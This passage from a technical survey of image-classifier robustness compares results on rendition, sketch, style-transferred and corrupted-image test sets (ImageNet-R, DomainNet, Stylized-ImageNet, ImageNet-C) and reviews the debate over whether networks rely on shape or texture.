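Some art got into ImageNet's other classes too, despite the ban. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used an automatic classifier to estimate that renditions make up 0.4% to 1.2% of the training images, or roughly 5,000 to 15,000 pictures. In the validation set, Volkov and colleagues marked 410 images that show a rendition and contain only one ImageNet class. All ten recent models they tested did worse on these than on single-class images in general, but the differences were small. EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, had the largest drop, from 88.8% to 79.0%. Annotators looking for photographs had accepted these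 images, so they are probably closer to ordinary photographs than most of ImageNet-R.

Accuracy dropped much more on ImageNet-R. A ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ImageNet photographs from the same 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

### What reduces the error on renditions

Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether a larger model, more training data or altered training images would help. One way of altering images was their own method, DeepAugment, which passes each training photograph through a network that normally compresses and restores images or sharpens them. DeepAugment makes random changes to this network, such as setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their sign. The output still shows the object, but with strange colours, smears and textures. The classifier then trains on the clean and distorted versions together. The team also tested AugMix and style transfer. AugMix,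 an earlier method, applies random combinations of simple edits, such as shifting the picture or reducing its number of colours. Style transfer repaints the training photographs in the styles of artworks.

| Model | Error on ImageNet photographs | Error on ImageNet-R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 points |
| Pretrained on about ten times as many labelled images | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
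| Trained with speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 54.0 |
| Trained with style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 49.6 |
| Trained with AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 51.8 |
| Trained with DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 |
| Trained with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| Trained against tiny, deliberately misleading pixel changes | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
| ResNet-152, a larger model | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |

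The model with the smallest gap is the worst on both sets, which is another reason not to rank models by the gap alone. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error on ImageNet-R by almost 11 points with hardly any loss of accuracy on photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as evidence that altering training images can help with natural shifts.

"The Many Faces of Robustness" also argues that these methods work because they make a classifier rely less on natural textures. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Using a ResNet-152 helped about as much as style transfer did, although its training photographs kept their normal textures. DeepAugment also changes colours and edges, so its benefit may not come only from changing textures.

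The small effect of pretraining probably depends on what the extra images showed. For the results in the table, these images came from the full ImageNet collection. Pretraining on a billion Instagram images did help, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not consider this a fair comparison because Instagram has many renditions.

### ImageNet-D (DomainNet)

ImageNet-R does not record each image's style, so a single score combines origami with oil paintings. DomainNet covers 345 classes and divides its images by style into six domains: photographs ("Real"), paintings, clip art, sketches, infographics and "Quickdraw", doodles by players of the online game Quick Draw!. According to *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018), which introduced DomainNet, the images outside Quickdraw came from searches such as "aeroplane painting". *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image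 Classification* (2021) reports that DomainNet has 586,575 images and that 20 annotators spent 2,500 hours removing wrongly labelled ones.

Researchers built DomainNet to test methods that train on some domains and adapt to another. Its classes differ from ImageNet's, so it could not be used directly to test ImageNet classifiers. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) introduced ImageNet-D (DomainNet), which matches 164 of DomainNet's classes to 463 ImageNet classes. For a picture labelled "bird", for example, any of ImageNet's 39 bird classes counts as correct.

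The table gives the error rates of three models. The last column shows the share of photographs that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in their samples of ImageNet and the full DomainNet.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | EfficientNet-L2 | Photographs in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 23.9% | 23.3% | 11.6% | 93% |
| Real | 40.1% | 39.2% | 29.2% | 84% |
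| Painting | 65.1% | 58.7% | 42.7% | 10% |
| Clipart | 76.0% | 68.4% | 45.0% | 5% |
| Sketch | 82.0% | 75.2% | 56.4% | 2% |
| Infograph | 89.6% | 88.1% | 77.9% | 13% |
| Quickdraw | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 0% |

Some of the wrong labels are partly correct descriptions of the image. The ResNet-50 often classified clip art and paintings as "comic book" and infographics as "website", both of which are ImageNet classes. It often classified sketches as "envelope", perhaps because of the pale paper.

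Rusak and colleagues also continued training the models on the unlabelled test images, using the models' own predictions as labels. This reduced EfficientNet-L2's error on clip art from 45.0% to 37.9% but raised it on infographics from 77.9% to 94.3%. Most of its initial predictions for infographics were wrong, so the extra training probably reinforced its errors.

### Why "Real" is also difficult

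EfficientNet-L2's error rose from 11.6% on ImageNet to 29.2% on Real, although most Real images are ordinary photographs. In a sample from Real, about 11% of the images were renditions and another 5% were ambiguous, but these cannot explain the whole increase. Even if the model had failed on all of them, its error on the remaining photographs would still have been about 15%. If it had failed on only half, that error would have been about 25%.

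The 11.6% error is also an imperfect baseline, because it covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes and counts only the exact class as correct. Giving credit for any bird would lower the error on ImageNet too, so the increase may be even larger when both are scored the same way. The rest of the increase could come from wrong labels, cluttered scenes or differences between what a search engine returns for a word and what ImageNet's annotators accepted for a class.

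This changes how much of the error on the other domains we can attribute to style. EfficientNet-L2's error on paintings is 31 points higher than on ImageNet, but 13.5 points higher than on Real. For the ResNet-50, the increase is 41 points over ImageNet and 25 over Real. Real is the better baseline because its images have the same classes as the other domains and came from similar searches. Subtracting its error gives only a rough estimate of the effect of style, since labels and clutter may cause more errors in one domain than in another.

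The other results also suggest that Real tests something different. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the ResNet-50's error by six to eight points on paintings, clip art and sketches, but by less than one point on Real. When Rusak and colleagues ranked a range of models by their error on each set, the ImageNet-R ranking correlated above 0.8 with the ranking on every domain except Real, where the correlation was almost zero. A model that handles renditions better is therefore not necessarily better at recognising photographs from a new source.

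### PACS, Im4Sketch and the choice of classes

PACS, a smaller and older collection, has four styles (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches) but only seven classes. Researchers usually train a model on three of the styles and test it on the fourth. In results that Wang and colleagues compiled, AlexNet's accuracy was 87.7% when photographs were the unseen style, about 63% for paintings or cartoons, and 54% for sketches, the only style without colour. Random guessing would give about 14%.

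Some of ImageNet-Sketch's 1,000 classes may be impossible to tell apart in a drawing. ImageNet has separate classes for American black bears and polar bears, which differ mainly in colour, and a black-and-white outline may fit either. In *Edge Augmentation for Large-Scale Sketch Recognition without Sketches*, Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2022) therefore merged classes that a person would draw the same way, including the two bears, African and Indian elephants, and more than 100 breeds of dog. They then added classes from other collections, mainly DomainNet. The resulting dataset, Im4Sketch, has about a million photographs in 874 classes for training and validation, and 80,582 sketches in 393 of these classes for testing.

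They used it to test whether a classifier can learn to recognise sketches without seeing any during training. They used three edge-detection programs to turn the training photographs into thin black-and-white outlines, varying the settings at random so that the amount of detail differed. The table compares a ResNet-101 trained on ordinary photographs with one trained on these outlines. In the two "own classes" columns, predictions were limited to the classes that occur in that column's source of sketches.

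| Source of the sketches | Sketches | Photographs, all 874 classes | Photographs, own classes | Outlines, all 874 classes | Outlines, own classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickdraw, from DomainNet | 51,750 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| TU-Berlin | 17,840 | 12.0% | 13.9% | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| Sketchy | 7,063 | 3.9% | 12.4% | 26.0% | 42.6% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 11.6% | 42.2% | 24.7% | 62.7% |
| All | 80,582 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 11.3% | 12.7% |

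Training on outlines helped with every source, but much less with Quickdraw than with the others. Quickdraw's doodles make up 64% of the test sketches, so the overall figure mostly reflects how well a model handles them. In the PACS row, the model trained on photographs recognised 11.6% of the sketches when choosing among all 874 classes and 42.2% when choosing among only seven. Because accuracy depends so much on the number of possible answers, a high score on PACS sketches is not comparable with one on ImageNet-Sketch.

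In *The Im4Sketch Dataset*, Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum offer the images for download as edge maps, with the output of one edge detector in each colour channel. Anyone who wants to test an ordinary classifier on the original pictures has to get them from the source collections.

### What changes along with the style

The DomainNet styles differ in several ways. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) notes that sketches and doodles are mostly grey, while paintings are often about as detailed as photographs. *Learning Domain Adaptive Features with Unlabeled Domain Bridges* (2019) describes clip art as similar to photographs in colour but to sketches in its strokes, and doodles as only simple strokes. Error rates rise roughly in this order, from paintings to clip art, sketches and doodles. This fits the idea that classifiers do worse as pictures lose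 the clues found in photographs, but it doesn't show which clue matters most, because several disappear together. Infographics are an exception. Classifiers do very badly on them even though some contain photographs, which may be because text and other graphics surround the object.

Background and pose change too. A painter may put a chair in a furnished room, while a sketch usually leaves it on blank paper. A blank background removes both helpful and misleading surroundings, so it could raise or lower accuracy. People also tend to draw things from an angle that makes them easy to recognise, such as a bicycle from the side. Sketches may therefore include fewer awkward viewpoints than ObjectNet, and the effect of the drawing style could be larger than the fall in accuracy suggests.

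The amount of detail varies within a single style. A careful pencil drawing may show individual hairs in a dog's coat, while a doodle of the same dog may consist of five lines. A sparse drawing may contain enough information to support the label "dog" but not "Norfolk terrier". Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that people recognise line drawings as quickly and accurately as photographs, but this doesn't mean that people could tell apart the 120 dog breeds in ImageNet-Sketch.

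People depict some things far more often than others. ImageNet-R includes only classes with enough renditions, which may be those with the most distinctive shapes. Its styles are probably spread unevenly across these classes, with more paintings of lighthouses and more plush toys of pandas. If a classifier does badly on lighthouses, we can't tell from its score whether it struggles with lighthouses or with paintings.

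ImageNet-D (DomainNet) avoids this last problem to some extent, because all 164 classes occur in all six domains. Its per-domain results can show which styles a model classifies least accurately, and whether a change in training helps with clip art but not with photographs. They cannot show how much of the error on clip art is due to flat colour, missing background or exaggerated shape, because the clip art and the photographs show different objects, and different people chose how to present them.

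Separating these causes requires the same object in the same pose in both styles. Sketchy comes closest among these collections, because people drew its sketches from particular photographs. Its test part has 1,250 photographs and 7,063 sketches of them, so a researcher could compare a classifier's answer for each photograph with its answers for the five or six sketches of it. The object and roughly the pose would be the same, although the person drawing would still have chosen which details to leave out. The sketches for Sketchy's 125 classes took 3,921 hours to draw. An algorithm can restyle any photograph in seconds and keep its layout, but the result is not an artist's work.

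## Photographs restyled by algorithm: texture against shape

Restyling a photograph by algorithm leaves the object in roughly the same place and pose, so researchers can compare a classifier's predictions before and after the change. They have used restyled photographs mainly to test whether classifiers recognise objects by shape or by texture, meaning repeated surface patterns such as fur, bark or wood grain.

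### How style transfer works

Style transfer combines two pictures, typically a photograph and a painting, into one with the layout of the photograph and the colours and brushwork of the painting. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, did this with a convolutional network that could already recognise objects. Each layer of such a network applies many filters to the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that gives the strength of the filter's response at each position.

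For the content, Gatys and colleagues used the feature maps of one high layer, which preserve the arrangement of objects without fixing every pixel. For the style, they ignored positions and recorded only how strongly pairs of filters respond in the same places:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

Here Fᵢₖ is the response of filter i at position k. Because the sum covers all positions, it doesn't depend on where in the picture the responses occur. The algorithm starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to reduce

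a × (difference in content from the photograph) + b × (difference in style from the painting)

where a and b set the balance between the two. Usually no picture matches both exactly, and Gatys and colleagues acknowledged that content and style can't be completely separated.

Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, made the process much faster by adjusting the feature maps directly. An encoder, which consists of the first layers of a trained network, turns both pictures into feature maps. Adaptive instance normalisation, or AdaIN, then gives each of the photograph's maps the mean and spread of the painting's map for the same filter:

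AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) × (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

In this formula, x is a feature map of the photograph, y is the matching map of the painting, μ is the mean over all positions and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose a filter that detects brushstrokes has the values 1, 1, 3 and 3 at four positions in the photograph, so the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. If the painting's map has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the new values are 6, 6, 14 and 14. The filter now responds as strongly as it does to the painting, but the last two positions still have higher values than the first two, so the photograph keeps its layout. A decoder trained for this purpose turns the adjusted maps back into a picture. A setting α, which ranges from 0 (no restyling) to 1 (full restyling), controls how the adjusted maps are blended with the original ones.

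The older method took about 14 seconds to restyle a 256 × 256 pixel image, and AdaIN took about 0.03 seconds. At those speeds, restyling all of ImageNet's training images on one graphics card would take about seven months with the older method and ten hours with AdaIN.

### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) introduced Stylized-ImageNet in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks). They used AdaIN to restyle every ImageNet training and validation image once, at full strength, with a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Because the choice is random, the new texture gives no information about the class.

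The table gives top-5 accuracy for a ResNet-50 and three BagNets, which are ResNet-50s modified to use only small patches of a picture, so they cannot use an object's overall shape.

| Model | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on Stylized-ImageNet, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
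| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

A classifier limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels reaches 70% accuracy on ImageNet but only 10% on Stylized-ImageNet. ImageNet photographs therefore contain many small clues to the class, and restyling removes most of them.

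AdaIN changes colours and distorts outlines as well as replacing texture, so the ResNet-50's fall to 16.4% doesn't prove that it relied on texture. But most of the restyled pictures still contain enough information to be classified correctly, since a ResNet-50 trained on them reaches 79.0%.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude from the 82.6% in the last column that what a network learns from restyled pictures carries over well to photographs, but not the reverse. However, this network had already been trained on ImageNet before they trained it for 60 passes through Stylized-ImageNet, so some of its accuracy on photographs may be left over from the earlier training.

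### Silhouettes, edges and textures

To test shape and texture separately, Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 broad classes such as bear, bottle and truck. From each picture, they made a greyscale version, a black silhouette of the object, and an image of only the lines found by an edge detector. They also collected 48 texture images, three per class. For animals, these were usually close-ups of skin or fur. Man-made objects often have no distinctive surface, so the texture for "bottle" was a picture of many bottles side by side.

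People saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. People and four ImageNet-trained networks recognised nearly all the original, greyscale and texture images. The networks were certain to succeed on the original and texture images, because Geirhos and colleagues had kept only those that all four classified correctly. The networks were much worse than people at recognising silhouettes, and the difference was even larger for edge images.

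This could mean that the networks needed texture, or just that they did badly on pictures unlike the photographs they were trained on. ImageNet-Sketch has the same ambiguity.

### Cue-conflict images and shape bias

Geirhos and colleagues made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used a slower style transfer method than the one used for Stylized-ImageNet, so that networks trained on that dataset would not benefit from having seen the same algorithm's output. The 160 object images and 48 texture images allow 7,680 combinations, of which they made 1,280, five for each pairing of a shape class with a texture class. In 80 of these, both cues come from the same class, so only the other 1,200 are used to compare shape with texture.

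They then calculated each model's shape bias:

shape bias = answers that match the shape / (answers that match the shape + answers that match the texture)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Among the ImageNet-trained networks, AlexNet had a shape bias of 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Training a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet raised its shape bias to 81%.

Unlike the other shifted test sets, cue-conflict images have no correct label. The experimenters told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. Shape bias therefore describes how a model responds to contradictory cues, and a higher value doesn't mean the model is more accurate.

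### How much of the picture each cue fills

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the white background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested how much this matters by editing the cue-conflict images and giving them to the same ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The last three columns can be calculated from the shape bias and the share of images for which the model's answer matched either cue.

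| Version of the images | Shape bias | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture | Answers matching neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| Landscape as background | 55.2% | 32% | 26% | 41% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| White background, object at half size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| White background, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% | 57% |

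The same network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 66.3% when the textured background was removed, and to 87.7% when the object was also made smaller. Both changes favour shape, because a white background makes the outline stand out more, and shrinking an object reduces its textured area faster than the length of its outline. With the landscape background, which is probably a fairer test, the network still matched the shape slightly more often than the texture.

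Geirhos and colleagues had run a related control, filling silhouettes with texture and leaving the background white. The networks were still biased towards texture on these images, but less so. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to contours inside the object, such as a cat's eyes and the line of its legs, which style transfer preserves but silhouettes lack.

Wolff and Wolff trained small networks on artificial images made from three shapes, three textures and four colours, then tested them on images with conflicting features. The networks mostly relied on whichever feature covered more pixels, and their preference reversed when the large and small features swapped sizes. With size controlled, the networks had no general preference for texture. These images are much simpler than photographs, so the result may not hold for ImageNet.

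### Textures that contain shapes

A network that labels a picture covered in small bottles "bottle" may well be recognising their shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the supposed textures also contain colour, contours and parts of silhouettes, as in their example of a boat restyled with a picture of chairs.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, looked for this kind of leakage across many networks. They compared the classes that networks recognised well from each cue in the cue-conflict images with those they recognised well from pure shape images, which showed only silhouettes or edges. Without leakage, results for the shape cue should correlate with results for both silhouettes and edges, and results for the texture cue should correlate with neither. The shape-cue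 results correlated mainly with those for edges, and the texture-cue results correlated partly with those for the pure shape images.

Many of the textures are also hard for people to recognise. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in cue-conflict images, they correctly named the shape 78% of the time and the texture 42%. This difference would produce some shape bias even in people with no preference. If a person recognised each cue independently at these rates and chose at random after recognising both, their shape bias would be about 71%. Geirhos and colleagues measured a much higher 95.9%, so people probably do favour shape, though by less than that figure suggests.

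Burgert and colleagues also object to the human result because the icons that participants clicked on were silhouettes of the classes, which may have encouraged them to match outlines. Geirhos and colleagues had asked ten other people to ignore the shape and choose the texture, but they still often chose the shape. Shape may be hard to ignore, but the icons and the unclear textures could also explain this.

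### What the ratio leaves out

Shape bias also doesn't measure how often a model recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of one model that matches the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, and another that matches them in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the second matches each cue ten times as often. Similarly, when Wolff and Wolff shrank the object from half to a quarter of its size, the shape bias rose from 87.7% to 89.1%, even though the network matched the shape in fewer images.

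Limiting the possible answers can also change the result. If a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third, a test that includes cats and dogs but no rabbits counts its answer as "cat". Kim and colleagues found that when answers were limited in this way, convolutional networks on average matched the shape in 20% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 30%. With all of ImageNet's classes available, they matched the shape in 4% and the texture in 21%, so shape's share of the matching answers fell from 40% to 16%. The full set of classes is closer to how a classifier normally works, but the limited set allows a fairer comparison with people, who also had only 16 options.

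### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues took 800 photographs from the same 16 classes, weakened one kind of information at a time instead of creating conflicting cues, and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the object's overall form, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up many of its parts. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but mostly preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

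Twenty people took the test, choosing from a list of class names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
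| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy on the 6 × 6 pictures. A network that classified objects only by texture should have done well on them, because each square is about 37 pixels wide and its texture is intact. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like this ResNet-50 rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and that the cue-conflict results may reflect this rather than a texture bias.

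The comparison between shape and texture is less clear than it looks in the table, because the alterations differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing leaves about 52% of the texture, while 6 × 6 shuffling leaves only about 18% of the shape. Removing more texture might have reduced accuracy much further, but stronger filters also damage the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges between the squares, which could cause a network to make errors. Comparing people and networks on the same altered pictures avoids the problem of unequal strength. People lost about 2% of their accuracy when the texture was smoothed, while the ResNet-50 with basic training lost about 20%, so the network seems to depend on texture more than people do.

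### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues built a test set, REFINED-BIAS, in which each picture contains only one cue, either shape or texture. It has 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes have distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten have distinctive textures, such as strawberries and brain coral. For the shape images, they isolated the object, blurred its surface and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture images, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranged them. They then removed unclear pictures by hand.

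They compared how clear the cues are using Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between people. Kappa is 1 if people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

| Test set | Agreement on shape | Agreement on texture | Human accuracy on shape | Human accuracy on texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict images | 0.73 | 0.29 | 78% | 42% |
| REFINED-BIAS | 0.98 | 0.80 | 99% | 87% |

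The new pictures are much easier to recognise, partly because of how Kim and colleagues processed them. They also chose more distinctive classes, and no picture has a second cue to distract people.

REFINED-BIAS gives each model separate scores for shape and texture instead of only a ratio:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

Here N is the number of images and rᵢ is the position of the correct class in the model's ranking of all classes for image i. A correct class scores 1 if ranked first and 1/2 if ranked second. A model's texture preference is its texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. For an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, this was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

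A value of 0.49 means that the network did about equally well on the two halves of the set. It doesn't show which cue the network would follow if an image contained both, and it depends on which classes are in each half. Harder textures would lower the value even if the network stayed the same. The shape images may also be less familiar to a classifier than the texture images, since photographs rarely contain white lines on black. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this concern and reply that networks recognise their images much more often than the cue-conflict ones.

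Kim and colleagues checked REFINED-BIAS on 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, to see whether the results matched their expectations. Networks whose training was meant to encourage the use of shape had a higher shape preference on REFINED-BIAS, but on the cue-conflict images only some of these training methods raised it. In response to Burgert and colleagues, they argue that suppressing cues doesn't fully account for fine texture, and report that the suppression method also failed to show the expected shift towards shape. These checks depend on the expectations being correct. For example, Kim and colleagues assumed that training against tiny, deliberately misleading pixel changes should not affect shape preference, so they counted the increase on cue-conflict images as a fault of that test.

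### What survives of the original conclusions

Geirhos and colleagues' claim that people and ImageNet-trained networks use different clues has held up well. Smoothing texture lowers the networks' accuracy more than people's. Even on REFINED-BIAS, people were more accurate on shape (99%) than on texture (87%), while ImageNet-trained convolutional networks averaged 46% on shape and 63% on texture. People and networks chose from different numbers of classes, so we can compare which clue each did better on, but not the accuracies themselves.

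There is much weaker evidence that these networks generally classify objects by texture instead of shape. A ResNet-50's shape bias can be 21% or 88% depending on the background and the object's size, and its accuracy drops sharply on images that keep their texture but lose much of their shape.

Good evidence supports their view that training matters more than the convolutional design. Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, and a modern training method more than doubled the accuracy the network kept on the 6 × 6 pictures. Burgert and colleagues also found that ResNet-50s trained on satellite and aerial photographs depended much more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs.

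Geirhos and colleagues also argued that relying more on shape makes a network more robust, but their results are mixed. The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet did better than the standard one on most distortions in their main experiment. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of digital damage, its error score was 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network's 76.7. Training on both ordinary and restyled photographs lowered the score to 69.3. The benefit may therefore come from more varied training pictures. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work that found restyling can improve robustness without help from shape bias.

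### ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing

In *ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing*, Salvador and Oberman (2022) converted ImageNet photographs into cartoons and coloured pencil drawings while keeping the original labels. They made the cartoons with a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce pictures that another cannot tell from real examples. According to the AI news site Synced (2020), this system extracts several aspects of a picture separately, so users can adjust how much each one affects the result. They made the drawings with simple image processing based on a method from 2012.

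The table shows the accuracy of six of the eight models that Salvador and Oberman tested.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-Cartoon | ImageNet-Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 39.1% | 15.5% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 49.6% | 20.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 57.1% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 54.0% | 23.7% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 81.1% | 69.0% | 46.9% |
| ConvNeXt-S, a newer convolutional network | 83.3% | 69.0% | 44.6% |

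The ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 22 points on the cartoons and 52 on the drawings. VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 are almost equally accurate on photographs but differ by about seven points on each restyled set, so accuracy on photographs doesn't fully predict accuracy on restyled images. The drop on the drawings is harder to interpret without knowing how many of them people can recognise.

### Restyled photographs and real artworks

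Restyled photographs are better than real artworks for measuring the effect of a particular change, because the object, pose and background stay nearly the same. Any wrong labels also stay the same, so they largely cancel out of the difference in accuracy between the original and restyled photographs.

A restyling algorithm changes only some of what an artist would change. ImageNet-Cartoon, for example, keeps the proportions and background of the photograph. Similar scores on restyled photographs and real drawings can therefore have different causes. AlexNet recognised 15.5% of the pictures in ImageNet-Drawing, which keep their colour and background, and 12.0% of the real sketches in ImageNet-Sketch, which are black and white and often have no background.

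Gains on restyled photographs also carry over only partly to real art. Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised a ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy on restyled photographs by more than 60 points, but training with style transfer lowered its top-1 error on the real renditions in ImageNet-R by only about five points. Top-5 accuracy and top-1 error are not directly comparable, but the much smaller gain suggests that unfamiliar texture is only one reason classifiers misclassify art.

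## Distorted photographs and comparisons with people

Most of the flawed pictures that a classifier receives have simple problems, such as camera shake, poor light or heavy compression. A program can imitate these corruptions on any labelled photograph, which makes it easy to build a shifted test set. The program can also distort a picture so badly that nobody could recognise the object, so some researchers have tested people on the same images.

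### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (common in low light), shot noise (from the random arrival of light), impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, camera motion, zoom |
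| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions has five strengths, from barely noticeable to severe, so every photograph appears in 75 versions. The program adds random variation where possible, so the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train models on the 15 corruptions, but allow training on any other images and alterations. They provide four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation.

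A companion set, ImageNet-P, contains short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. When the picture changed in scale, a ResNet-18's top prediction differed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. If E(s, c) is the share of images that the model gets wrong under corruption c at strength s, then

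corruption error = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

AlexNet misclassifies 81.9% of foggy images on average over the five fog strengths, and a ResNet-50 misclassifies about 54%. The ResNet-50's corruption error for fog is therefore 54 / 81.9, or 66%. The table shows the same calculation for three other corruptions.

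| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's average error | ResNet-50's corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 71% | 80% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 54% | 66% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 47% | 77% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32% | 57% |

The ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on compressed pictures than on foggy ones, but its corruption error is higher for compression. This is because corruption error is the ratio of a model's error to AlexNet's, and AlexNet also makes fairly few mistakes on compressed pictures. The ratio is useful for comparing models on one corruption, but not for finding which corruption a model handles worst.

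Over all 15 corruptions, the ResNet-50 has a mean corruption error of 76.7%. Much of its advantage over AlexNet comes from being more accurate on clean photographs, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. For Gaussian noise, this gives (71 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5), or about 104%. The ResNet-50's average is 105%, so corruption reduces its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's. They conclude that robustness itself barely changed between the two networks.

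Like the accuracy gap, the relative score favours inaccurate models because they have less accuracy to lose. ResNeXt-101, a larger and more accurate network, improved on both measures, with a mean corruption error of 62.2% and a relative mean corruption error of 80.1%.

When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a noise-removal program on the pictures before the ResNet-50 classified them, its mean corruption error rose from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because the program also removed fine detail from pictures without noise.

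### Training that resembles the test

Researchers can follow the rule against training on the test corruptions and still train on something very similar. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes, and tested them on motion blur, which none of the training pictures had. Classifiers did much better if their training pictures combined several shifted or otherwise reshaped copies of the same image, which together look like a blur. Training on altered colours didn't help.

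To measure such similarities, Mintun and colleagues passed pictures through a trained network before and after an alteration. They described each alteration t by the average change it caused in the network's last hidden layer:

f(t) = average over pictures x of [features of t(x) − features of x]

The distance between a training method and a corruption is then

minimum over sampled training alterations a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

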